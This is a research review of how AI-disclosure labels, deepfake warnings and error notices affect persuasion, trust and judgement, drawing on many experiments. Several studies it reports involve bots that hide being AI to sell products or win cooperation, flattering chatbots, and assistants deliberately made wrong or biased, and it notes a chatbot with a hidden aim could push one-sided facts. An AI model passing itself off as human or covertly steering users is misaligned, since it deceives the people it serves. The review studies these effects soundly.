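None of these differences is statistically significant. The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was, how confident they felt in their view of the policy, or whether they intended to share the message. This wasn't because people missed or doubted the labels, since 92.0% of those who saw one believed it.

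The comparison with unlabelled messages matters most for the law, because human writing would normally carry no label under a labelling rule. In that comparison, the data rule out a reduction in persuasion of more than about 1.7 points, less than a fifth of the messages' effect. The comparison with a human expert is less conclusive. The researchers planned a sample large enough to detect a gap of 3 points, and they acknowledge that they could have missed a smaller one.

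Older people may be an exception. Messages labeled as AI persuaded them about 3 points less than messages labeled as human, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The researchers found no such variation by political party, education, knowledge of the policy or experience with AI.

These results describe Americans in 2024. According to Gallegos and colleagues' 2025 preprint, GPT-4o wrote the messages in June 2024, and participants took the survey on 1 and 2 July. They were recruited through Prolific, an online research platform whose users are relatively familiar with AI-written text. People who rarely use AI might react differently, and so might the same participants if they were surveyed now.

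### Conversations about conspiracy theories

A chatbot can answer objections, which a written message can't. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, studied 955 people who believed a conspiracy theory or another claim that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific one. Over two rounds of conversation, GPT-4o used facts and evidence to try to talk each person out of the belief. The researchers told some people they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert".

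Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5. Neither drop depended significantly on the label or on whether GPT-4o wrote in a more human-like style.

However, an "expert" could be an AI, so the two groups may have had similar beliefs about their partner. In comments afterwards, 45% of people in the expert group clearly described their partner as human and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. The result stayed the same when the researchers excluded those who suspected an AI.

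A newer experiment with a similar design did find a difference. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), people in the United States and Britain with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine discussed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Some knew it was an AI, while others thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers supported this deception with backstories, delays and spelling mistakes.

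Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 points among those who thought they were talking to a human. Confidence barely changed in a control group that chatted about the fire department.

Some of that gap may exist because the researchers left out 87 people, roughly a third of the group, who doubted that their partner was human. Sceptical people may also be harder to persuade. Including them would shrink the gap from 5.9 points to about 4 if they had changed their minds only as much as the people who knew about the AI, and to less than 2 if they hadn't changed their minds at all.

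Ballot and colleagues suggest other reasons why the result differs from the earlier one. People may care more about who is speaking when the subject is their own health than when it is the assassination of President Kennedy. People may also have become warier of chatbots. In this experiment, participants who knew they were talking to an AI rated it as less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom to decide.

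Older research is closer to Boissin and colleagues' result. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. The meta-analysis found that AI and human sources were equally effective at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was less effective at changing intentions.

In both experiments the AI argued against false beliefs, and in the COVID-19 experiment, people who knew the source was an AI kept more of their false beliefs. Neither team tested a chatbot that promoted a conspiracy theory, so their results can't show whether the label helps people tell true claims from false ones.

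### When people took a bot for a person

Two experiments published in 2019, before today's chatbots, found much larger effects. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) analysed sales calls made by human staff or bots to more than 6,200 customers. Bots that didn't identify themselves as bots sold as much as skilled staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When bots identified themselves before the conversation, purchases fell by about 80%.

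Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, and their calls were shorter. They also thought the bot knew less and had less empathy. The effect was weaker when the disclosure came later in the call, or when customers had used AI before.

This shows that telling people they are dealing with an AI can change what they do with their money. Customers weren't necessarily better off, though, because some may have turned down a product that would have suited them.

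In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a human or a bot. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate. They do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each gains most by not cooperating while the other does. About half of the players received false information about whether their partner was human.

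Players cooperated more with bots they believed were human than with real humans. When players knew that their partner was a bot, cooperation dropped by about ten percentage points, which eliminated the bots' advantage. Players also cooperated less with real humans they believed were bots.

This distrust persisted over 50 rounds. The researchers also told 190 other players that people do better if they treat the bot like a human, but these players behaved much like those told only that it was a bot. Players who cooperated more tended to earn more, so the disclosure probably cost people money.

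### Did the label tell people anything new?

A notice can only change someone's mind about who they are dealing with if they were wrong or unsure before. People in the sales and cooperation experiments had good reason to think their partner was human, whereas someone who opens a chatbot app already knows they are talking to an AI. The table shows that this difference could explain only part of the large effects found in the older experiments.

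| Experiment | What people believed without the AI label | What changed when people knew it was AI |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, sales calls | Probably that a person was calling | Purchases fell by about 80% |
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, cooperation game | Their partner was human | Cooperation fell by about 10 percentage points |
| Ballot and colleagues, COVID-19 conspiracy theories | Their partner was human | Belief fell by 7 points instead of about 13 |
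| Boissin and colleagues, conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs | Their partner was an "expert", whom at least 45% took for a human | No significant difference |
| Gallegos and colleagues, policy messages with a human label | A human expert wrote the message | No significant difference |
| Gallegos and colleagues, policy messages with no label | 39% thought a human wrote it, 31% an AI, and the rest were unsure | No significant difference |

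Almost everyone who saw a policy message labeled as human-written believed the label, yet the message persuaded them about as much as it persuaded people who saw an AI label. So disclosure doesn't necessarily make an AI's message less persuasive, even when people would otherwise think a person wrote it. The effect of disclosure probably also depends on the kind of exchange. A reader can judge an argument about drug imports without knowing who wrote it, but a player in the cooperation game has to guess what the other player will do next, and people may expect a machine to behave differently from a person.

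Sales may also have fallen because customers felt less need to be polite to a bot. In Sah and colleagues' lottery experiments, people took a worse prize partly because it felt awkward to refuse the adviser. Customers were curt when told they were talking to a bot, which suggests they found it easier to refuse. If so, disclosing that a seller is AI could protect people from pressure to buy, even if it doesn't make the seller's arguments less convincing.

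People still respond to the AI label in social situations, even now that AI is much better at conversation. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 492 people, using an exercise that helps strangers become close quickly. In emotional conversations, people felt closer to an AI than to a human partner, but only when they thought the AI was human. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, in the part that tested the label, people who believed they were talking to an AI felt less close and wrote shorter replies, whether or not their partner really was an AI.

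Disclosing that a source is AI is therefore most likely to matter when the AI could be mistaken for a person, such as on a phone call or in a private message from a stranger. The EU's exemption for chatbots that are obviously AI probably takes little protection away from users, because they would already know they were talking to an AI.

### Other explanations for the null results

The label on the policy messages had little effect, and this can't be because readers already knew an AI had written them. Only 31% of readers who saw no label thought so, compared with 94.6% of those who saw the AI label, so the label changed the beliefs of roughly two readers in three. If it made the message less persuasive only for those readers, the largest reduction that fits the data would be about 2.7 points per person, still much smaller than the messages' average effect of 9.74 points.

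Prior knowledge is a better explanation when people talk to a chatbot directly. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study of flattering chatbots, participants probably already knew they were talking to an AI, and the banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" didn't reduce the chatbot's influence.

Good arguments may also persuade people regardless of who makes them. Gallegos and colleagues point out that facts tend to do so, and their messages were based on evidence. The large effects in the cooperation game fit this explanation, because the players exchanged moves rather than arguments. Research by Ji and Zhang on corrections of health misinformation, described in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, fits it too. An "AI-written" label made the corrections less persuasive, but strong arguments made up for part of the loss.

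The COVID-19 experiment is harder to explain this way. Claude followed the same instructions under both labels and relied on argument, yet the label seemed to matter. Perhaps people check the source as well as the argument when a subject is important to them. A better test would put the same labels on strong arguments, weak arguments and false claims. If labels made only the weak arguments and false claims less persuasive, they would protect people, and the experiments on accurate messages would not have detected this.

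A third possibility is that people distrust AI but also credit it with expertise, and the two cancel out. The label on the policy messages described the AI as an expert, which may have encouraged people to see it that way. People who saw a plain "AI generated" badge might be more sceptical. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) found that AI labels made content seem less accurate but had few wider effects.

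Some evidence suggests that people differ in this way. Among people who knew they were debating COVID-19 with an AI, those who thought AI was better than humans at such discussions tended to change their minds more. But the researchers asked for this opinion after the conversation, so people may have rated AI highly because it had convinced them, or poorly because it had contradicted them. The policy experiment also offers little support, because experience with AI made no significant difference to how people responded to the labels.

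The word "expert" can't fully explain the null results, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's equivalence test also ruled out all but a small effect on persuasiveness when people were simply told that a chatbot was an AI. Good arguments and people's prior knowledge that the source was an AI seem to explain more. Neither explanation is reassuring when a chatbot has a hidden aim, because its users will usually know that it is an AI, and it can support that aim with accurate but one-sided facts.

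### Reminders in companion chatbots

The laws on companion chatbots rest on a different idea. Lawmakers expect most users to know the companion is an AI, but worry that these users will start to feel and act as if it weren't. New York lawmaker Alex Bores argues in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025) that a reminder "interrupts that process" of becoming attached to the chatbot.

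Some researchers and commentators want stronger reminders than the law requires. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a research review, suggests that a single notice may not prevent attachment, and that companion chatbots may need to remind people that they are talking to an AI during emotionally charged exchanges. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) calls for frequent reminders in emotionally sensitive conversations, and for referrals to human support when a user seems at risk.

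Public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo think that reminding users that a chatbot isn't human could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes their February 2026 opinion paper. They point out that people in relationships with chatbots already know that their companions aren't human and become strongly attached anyway. The interviews and other evidence in *She’s Like a Person but Better* (2025) fit this description. Users had deep feelings for their companions but denied that the chatbots had human qualities such as sentience.

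Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think that reminding users a companion chatbot isn't human could strengthen their attachment to it. People may confide in a chatbot because it won't judge them or gossip about them, and confiding in someone tends to make people feel closer. A reminder could therefore encourage users to share more.

The researchers worry most about lonely people. Suppose a widower talks to a companion chatbot every evening because he has no one else. He already knows it isn't human, but a message saying so may remind him how alone he is. They fear that, at worst, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts, because a user might want to leave this world to join the chatbot in its own. They mention a young person who expressed such a wish in a final message before dying by suicide. This case shows that people can have this wish, but it doesn't show that reminders cause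 it.

The closeness experiments by Kleinert and colleagues give Bores's argument some support, because people felt less close to a partner they believed was an AI. Those people also wrote shorter replies, which counts against the idea that people always open up more to machines. But the participants were strangers in a single exercise, and many had no reason to want an AI companion. A label may have no effect on a bond that has lasted for months, even if it makes a stranger seem less appealing.

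Other studies suggest who might be at risk, but they don't show whether reminders help. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to the companion app Replika for three weeks or to a control group. It found no overall effect on their social lives, but the chatbot had more impact on people who saw it as more human-like. Reminders might help if they changed that perception, though people who see a chatbot as human-like may also differ in other ways. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social ties who sought emotional support from companions. Reminders might affect these users the most, for better or worse.

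No published trial appears to have tested the reminders themselves. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo rely on what researchers know about attachment and loneliness, and Bores relies on a plausible account of how attachment grows. Researchers could test the reminders directly by giving them to some users of AI companions and not others, then comparing the two groups' attachment, loneliness and distress over several months. They would need to report results for lonely users separately, because an average could hide harm to them, and have a way to stop the reminders if someone became distressed.

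New York's three-hour schedule may also miss many of the people it is meant for. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), a company need not show the opening notice more than once a day. The widower could talk to his companion for two hours every evening and see only that notice, before the conversation had touched on anything painful. A user who talked for seven hours would see two more, at three and six hours, regardless of what they were discussing.

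California's advice to minors to take a break at least gives them something to do, as safe-use labels do, and it can be useful even if they remember that the companion is an AI. For adults, Laestadius suggests finding out when companies should send reminders and when to pause them. Pausing reminders could spare someone in distress, but the software would first have to detect the distress.

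## Do AI labels help people judge what is true or real?

Lawmakers require AI-content labels partly to protect people from misinformation, but people learn from a label only how someone made a post, not whether it is accurate. For example, a charity's correct report about a flood would get a label if it included an AI-generated picture, while a swindler's post using a real photograph of a different flood with a false caption would not.

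In most experiments, AI labels make people slightly less likely to believe labeled content, whether it is true or false, and don't make them better at telling the two apart. Warnings on fake videos reduce the videos' influence without removing it. Labels that mark a claim as false work better, but someone has to check the claim first.

### Lower trust is not better judgement

An example with invented numbers shows how AI labels differ from fact-checkers' labels. Suppose people see 100 true posts and 100 false ones, all made with AI, and without labels they believe 70 of the true posts and 40 of the false ones. With an AI label on every post, they would believe 60 true posts and 30 false ones. With a fact-checker's label on only the false posts, they would believe 70 true posts and 20 false ones.

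| | True posts believed | False posts believed | Gap | Correct judgements out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 70 | 40 | 30 | 130 |
| AI label on everything | 60 | 30 | 30 | 130 |
| "False" label on false posts | 70 | 20 | 50 | 150 |

The AI label hasn't changed people's discernment, measured here by the gap between their belief in true posts and in false ones. Belief in false posts fell by a quarter, but people now also reject ten true posts that they would have believed, so they make as many mistakes as before. A researcher who tested the label only on false posts would see only the drop in false beliefs and report a success.

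An AI label that makes people suspicious of posts in general helps if most posts are false and does harm if most are true, just as general wariness did harm in the earlier example, where most of the chatbot's recommendations were sound. People can't tell from the label alone what share of the posts they see is false.

### Headlines, photographs and science posts

An early paper, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, in 2023, Americans rated either the accuracy of 16 headlines or their willingness to share them. Half the headlines were true, and half were written by ChatGPT. An AI label lowered the ratings by 2.66 percentage points on average, compared with 9.33 for a label marking a headline as false. The AI label had a similar effect on true and false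 headlines, and it lowered ratings about as much for human-written headlines that wrongly carried it as for AI-written ones.

The second experiment helps explain why. Readers assumed that "AI-generated" meant AI had written the whole article. When Altay and Gilardi told them that a journalist had written it and AI had only polished the style, the label made no significant difference. Readers were reacting to their assumption, which would be wrong for many news organisations.

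Labels had a bigger effect on images. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with AI-generated images that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. In the first experiment, labeling the image as AI-generated reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, and labeling it as manipulated reduced belief by 0.27. In the second, a label that disclosed the use of AI and warned that the image could mislead people produced the largest drop (0.34). Labels that only disclosed the use of AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post. Because every image was misleading, the experiments can't show whether the labels would also reduce belief in accurate posts.

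In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge 24 posts, which combined true and false claims with AI-generated and human-made images in equal numbers. One group saw no labels, and two groups saw labels on AI-generated images. For one of the labelled groups, the researchers deliberately mislabelled a third of the posts.

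The labels helped people judge false claims that came with AI-generated images, as lawmakers would hope. In the groups with labels, 84.9% of judgements about these claims were correct, compared with 82.1% in the group without. But people with labels also became worse at recognising true claims that came with AI-generated images, and more willing to believe false claims that came with human-made ones. Overall, people with labels accepted 41% of the true claims and people without labels accepted 43%, while both accepted 28% of the false ones. Labels therefore made people very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones (d = 0.05), and the difference was barely statistically significant.

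The true posts with AI-generated images were a little artificial, because Höltervennhoff and colleagues couldn't find enough real ones and had to rewrite the captions of false posts to make them true. The result still fits the headline experiments. People used the label as a shortcut for judging whether the claim was true, which the label can't show.

A Chinese experiment in spring 2024 tested whether an AI label changes how credible people find accurate and false posts. Researchers had GPT-4 write four accurate and four false posts in the style of the social network Weibo, on subjects such as food washing and eye disease, using material from an official website that debunks scientific rumours. They added a red notice reading "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI" to posts at random, and 433 people rated the credibility of each post from 1 to 5.

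The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by 0.21 points and raised that of false ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. If their interaction coefficient is read in the usual way, the rise was about 0.7 points, which is very large for a one-line label. People who disliked AI marked the accurate posts down more.

The researchers suggest that people regard machines as objective, which makes claims that sound factual more believable, but also as cold and therefore poor at explaining things. They didn't test this. The notice may also have simply made people less sure of their own judgement, which would move ratings towards the middle of the scale. Both changes were in that direction, because the researchers had picked accurate posts that people already found credible and false posts that people already doubted.

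Eight posts on two subjects is a small basis for such a surprising result, and nobody appears to have replicated it. The closest evidence from China is *See, trust, and interact* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 high-school pupils in Henan province. A simple label raised pupils' trust in replies from AI bots but lowered their trust in news posts with AI-generated images. Each group had only about 20 pupils, so this is weak evidence that a label can increase trust in some settings. The reversal for false posts may be real, but it would be a mistake to base a law on it before someone repeats the eight-post experiment with many more posts.

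### What the wider reviews add

One meta-analysis combines 440 effects from 76,142 people who responded to work described as an AI's, usually in comparison with a human expert's. On average, people responded slightly less favorably to the AI (d = −0.21, 95% interval −0.29 to −0.14). But the results varied so much that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −1.20 to 0.78, a range that includes both strong aversion and strong preference. The aversion also seems to be fading. In studies from 2020 onwards, the label made no clear difference to what people thought (d = 0.02), though it still had a small negative effect on what they did (d = −0.19). Most of these studies concerned algorithms that give advice or make decisions, so they provide little evidence about whether labels help people tell true posts from false ones.

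A 2026 review by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific consortium based in Switzerland, found that labels modestly reduced the credibility of AI-made misinformation on average. The effects varied so widely that the panel advises against relying on labels alone. The review covered 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants, according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*.

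Information given in advance worked more consistently. Valenzuela and Herasimenka, who both work with the panel, give examples in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (2026), such as short explanations of how AI generates content and prompts to think about accuracy. These reduced the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. But discernment also means believing true claims, and Hoes and colleagues found that media-literacy tips can lower belief in those as well.

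### Fake confessions

An AI label seems more useful on a deepfake, because the way someone made the video affects whether viewers should believe it. If a man never spoke the words in his filmed confession, the film is no evidence of his guilt, and a viewer who believes the label should ignore the confession.

Deepfake videos still influence many viewers who have been warned about them. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, Americans watched a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admit to taking a bribe. In the third, British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer admit that she had been seen eating meat. Some viewers first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged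 as a deepfake video". Others read only a general warning that deepfakes exist, or no warning. In the first two experiments, a control group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words.

The table gives the share of viewers who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Viewers | Experiment 1 (bribe) | Experiment 2 (bribe) | Experiment 3 (eating meat) |
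|---|---|---|---|
| Fake video, no warning | Not tested | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Fake video, general warning | Not tested | 62.5% | Not tested |
| Fake video, specific warning | 53.3% | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Warned viewers who agreed the video was fake | 53.8% | 44.7% | 50.0% |
| Control video | 12.0% | 10.4% | Not tested |

The specific warning clearly helped. In the second experiment it cut the share by 39 percentage points, which is about half of the video's effect compared with the control version. But roughly half of the warned viewers still relied on a confession that they had just learned was fabricated. Disbelief in the warning can't explain this, because the share was about the same among those who agreed that the video was fake. (In the second experiment, that row includes people who saw the general warning.)

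Some of these viewers may have misunderstood the task. The official and the video were both fictional, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that people may have lost track of which fiction they were supposed to judge. Such viewers might have judged the official guilty within the video's story while knowing that the video was fake. Participants' written explanations gave no sign of this confusion, but people don't always notice when they are confused. The groups were also small. Only 34 people saw the fake video with a specific warning in the second experiment, so the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 64%.

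*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from two larger experiments, each with 1,250 British participants, that used a different story. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. A warning reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but warned viewers still believed in it more than did people who had only read about the accident. In the second experiment, some viewers also heard that the witness had convictions for fraud. The warning and this information together removed only about half of the video's effect.

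Spearing and colleagues think people dislike an incomplete story. Once viewers discount the accusation, they have nobody to blame for the accident, so they go back to blaming the only suspect. If this is right, a warning should work better when it comes with the true account of what happened, but such an account is rarely available for a fabricated video. The researchers also showed their warning alone on screen for at least five seconds, far longer than most people spend on a small badge in a feed, so real labels may well be less effective.

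Deepfakes can also damage the reputations of real politicians. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Hameleers and colleagues with over 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi and the Dutch politician Sybrand Buma lowered people's opinions of them, although most viewers found the videos hard to believe. Fact-checks reduced belief further but did not repair the damage. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week, though that would not help a politician targeted the day before an election.

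Wrong warnings are also a danger. When Clark and Lewandowsky flagged the genuine video of the official as a deepfake, the share of viewers who found him guilty based on it fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. A politician caught on camera could exploit this by calling the recording a fake. The general warning also reduced belief in the confession, whether the video was real or fake, without making people more likely to think the fake video was fake.

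### Items without a label

AI labels on some pictures in a feed may also lead people to take the unlabelled ones for real. Researchers first found this "implied truth effect" with fact-checks, when unchecked false stories seemed more credible beside stories marked as false. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

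Evidence is mixed on whether AI labels make people trust unlabelled content more. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, false claims with unlabelled human-made images gained credibility. Altay and Gilardi found no significant change in how people rated unlabelled headlines. *It Works When It Works*, a study of political images, may explain the difference. People who had seen labelled AI images were more inclined to think later unlabelled ones were human-made, but they had also become more suspicious of images in general, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

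An average near zero can still be harmful, though. Anyone who makes a fake to deceive people has good reason to leave the label off, and EU law doesn't require private individuals to add one. The unlabelled items therefore include the most dangerous fakes. If people come to trust unlabelled images because honest creators label their AI images, dishonest creators will benefit.

### The cost of honesty

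Disclosing AI use can also hurt honest creators. *The disclosure dilemma* (Long, 2025) tested public health messages on 1,500 people. When a message disclosed AI use at the start, people found it less credible and retained 17% less of the information. When they learned about the AI only afterwards, they trusted the source much less. People who were never told didn't suspect AI, as long as the message looked professional.

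If a health department discloses that it used AI to draft an accurate leaflet about measles, some parents will learn less from the leaflet. If it doesn't, it probably won't be found out, but it risks a larger loss of trust if a journalist discovers the omission. A department that expects to publish leaflets for decades therefore has good reason to disclose its use of AI, while an anonymous account that will be gone in a month does not. Without enforcement, the label mostly burdens people who care about their reputations.

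The penalty applies to art as well as facts. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) cites evidence that people rate a work of art lower once they learn that AI made it, even if they had already judged it without knowing. The penalty seems to depend on comparison. In a study of Airbnb profiles by Jakesch and colleagues, which *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* describes, people distrusted supposedly AI-written profiles only when they thought they were looking at a mixture of AI and human writing, which is also what a social media feed contains.

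A fuller label could reduce the penalty. People in the headline experiments stopped marking down AI-assisted articles once they knew that a journalist had done most of the work. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports research by Li and Lu in which readers responded better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said it had used them to protect someone's privacy than when it said it had used them to save money or gave no reason. But even with an explanation, readers trusted the organisation less than if it had used photographs. Publishers could also abuse fuller labels, since readers can't check how much of the work a journalist did.

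### Labels that mark a claim as false

Fact-checkers' labels address whether a post is true, which is what readers want to know. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments in which a total of 14,133 participants judged true and false news posts. Some participants saw warning labels on most of the false posts, and others saw no labels.

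*Fact-checking works* (Maldita.es, 2024) reports that fact-checkers' labels reduced belief in false posts by 27.6% and people's intention to share them by 24.7%. Even among people with little trust in fact-checkers, belief fell by 12.9% and intention to share by 16.7%. Maldita.es is a fact-checking organisation, but these figures come from randomised experiments. The report's other evidence is weaker. At least 53% of European Facebook and Instagram users who are about to share a post decide not to when they see a fact-checker's warning, but without a comparison group, we can't tell how many would have stopped at any interruption.

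A "false" label helps people tell true posts from false ones because it appears only on the false ones, which depends on the fact-checkers being right. It doesn't always reduce belief in false posts more than an AI label does. For the misleading images that Wittenberg and colleagues tested, a "False" label reduced belief by 0.23 standard deviations and an "AI-Generated" label by 0.14, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The two labels differ more in their effect on accurate posts, because a competent fact-checker doesn't label those "false".

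AI labels take much less work than fact-checks. Software can add a label within seconds to every image that carries a hidden mark, while a fact-checker may need a day to investigate one claim. By then, most people who will ever see the post have already seen it. Platforms could combine the two by using AI labels to show where content came from and saving fact-checkers' time for claims that are spreading quickly and could do harm. Altay and Gilardi likewise recommend that platforms label false AI content as false, not just as AI-generated.

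None of this helps much with a chatbot. Fact-checkers work on claims that many people can see, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, and usually nobody else reads it.

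## Do warnings help against an assistant that is wrong, biased or flattering?

Chatbot users mostly have to judge the answers themselves, usually with only a general warning near the chat box to help them. Researchers have tested such warnings with assistants deliberately made to give wrong answers, slant the text that people were writing, or flatter them.

Error warnings have sometimes helped people catch mistakes they could see for themselves. Bias warnings have made people trust a flattering chatbot less, but have not clearly reduced its influence on their opinions. The main exception is a warning that an AI favours the other political party. It made people resist the AI, but the AI in that experiment was correcting their misconceptions.

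### A diagnostic assistant with a blind spot

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people played doctors looking for an imaginary disease. Participants decided whether each picture of a tissue sample contained more dark cells or more light ones, because one of the colours indicated the disease. For the first 60 samples, an AI recommended "positive" or "negative". It was right about 50 of them and wrong about the other ten, which all had the same narrow majority of one colour (60% to 40%). Participants then classified another 25 samples without the AI.

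In the first experiment, the researchers told some of the 175 students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave the rest neither figure. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, tested a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible, they can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The third also included a group that worked without the AI throughout.

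The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | Group | AI on | AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Told that 20% of recommendations were wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | Told that 80% were correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Told neither | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
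| 3 | Worked without AI | 4% | 6% |

In the first two experiments, people who read about the AI's errors made fewer of these mistakes than people who didn't, and did about as well on samples where the AI was right. This means they had become better at judging when the AI was wrong, rather than only more wary of it. Vicente and Matute also conclude that it is better to emphasise an AI's errors than its accuracy. The averages fit this conclusion, but the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups didn't differ significantly from each other.

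The third experiment was less encouraging. The warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. After the researchers switched the AI off, warned participants made fewer mistakes than unwarned ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. Vicente and Matute still credit the warning with an effect after the AI was switched off, because the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI and the warned group didn't. That is weak evidence, since two similar groups can fall just on either side of the significance threshold when each is compared with a third.

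The second and third experiments used the same warning and nearly the same task, so it is reasonable to pool their results. Together, they show that while the AI was on, people misclassified about 24% of these samples with the warning and 32% without it. People working alone misclassified only 4%, so the warning seems to have prevented less than a third of the mistakes that the AI caused. The warning helped more once the AI was off, when people who had seen it misclassified about 14% and those who had not misclassified about 26%.

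Across all 60 samples in the third experiment, people with the AI made nearly four mistakes on average, whether or not they had read the warning, while people without it made about two. But this AI was right only 83% of the time on a task that people could do alone with 97% accuracy, so they would have done best to ignore it. Most people ask a chatbot about things they can't easily work out themselves, and in those cases a fallible assistant may still be better than none.

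People followed the AI even though most of them knew it made mistakes. In the third experiment, 81% of the unwarned participants said they had noticed mistakes, and on average they put the error rate at 19%, close to the true figure of 17%. A general warning would have told most of them what they found out anyway. They needed to know which recommendations to distrust, and a general warning doesn't identify those.

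### The notice that ChatGPT users see

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, tested a notice familiar to ChatGPT users: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." In the trial, 186 fourth-year medical students read about three patients and chose between two possible diagnoses for each. They then read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, supporting the diagnosis they hadn't chosen. The trial examined whether students who saw the notice would be less likely to change their diagnoses.

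They weren't, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people deal with AI errors. But the trial's title is a little too strong, because the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so ChatGPT's feedback contained no clear mistake for a careful student to catch. The trial shows that the notice didn't make students generally more resistant to advice, but not whether it would help them spot a plainly wrong diagnosis.

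A simple disclaimer did well on one of the two tasks in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), by Bo and colleagues. In that task, people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, with advice from a language model that was sometimes wrong. A disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, and it was the only method in the study to improve appropriate reliance. Highlighting the parts of an answer where the model's confidence was low also made people rely more on themselves when the advice was bad, but it seemed to make them reject some good advice too.

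On the second task, which involved estimating numbers, nothing tested, including the disclaimer, improved appropriate reliance. One possible reason is that someone who doubts the AI's estimate may have nothing better than their own guess, whereas an LSAT question contains everything they need to work out the answer themselves.

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt and have the weakest and most mixed effects of those they reviewed.

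### From doubt to checking

A general warning can fail at several points, which Blanchard and colleagues divide into scepticism, verification and reliance. Suppose an airline's chatbot tells a passenger that she can claim a discount after her flight. Scepticism is doubting the answer, verification is looking up the airline's policy, and reliance is acting on the answer by buying the ticket. She might suspect that the chatbot is wrong and still buy the ticket, because the policy is hard to find and the fare is about to go up. Nearly all the studies in the review measured reliance, but few measured doubt or checking directly, so when a warning fails, it is often unclear at which point.

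An experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar distinguishes between warning users and giving them a way to check answers. McVerry (2026) describes it in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State news release. The 477 participants thought they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each sent it one question from a list and got a false answer. Some answers were absurd, such as that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. Participants found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

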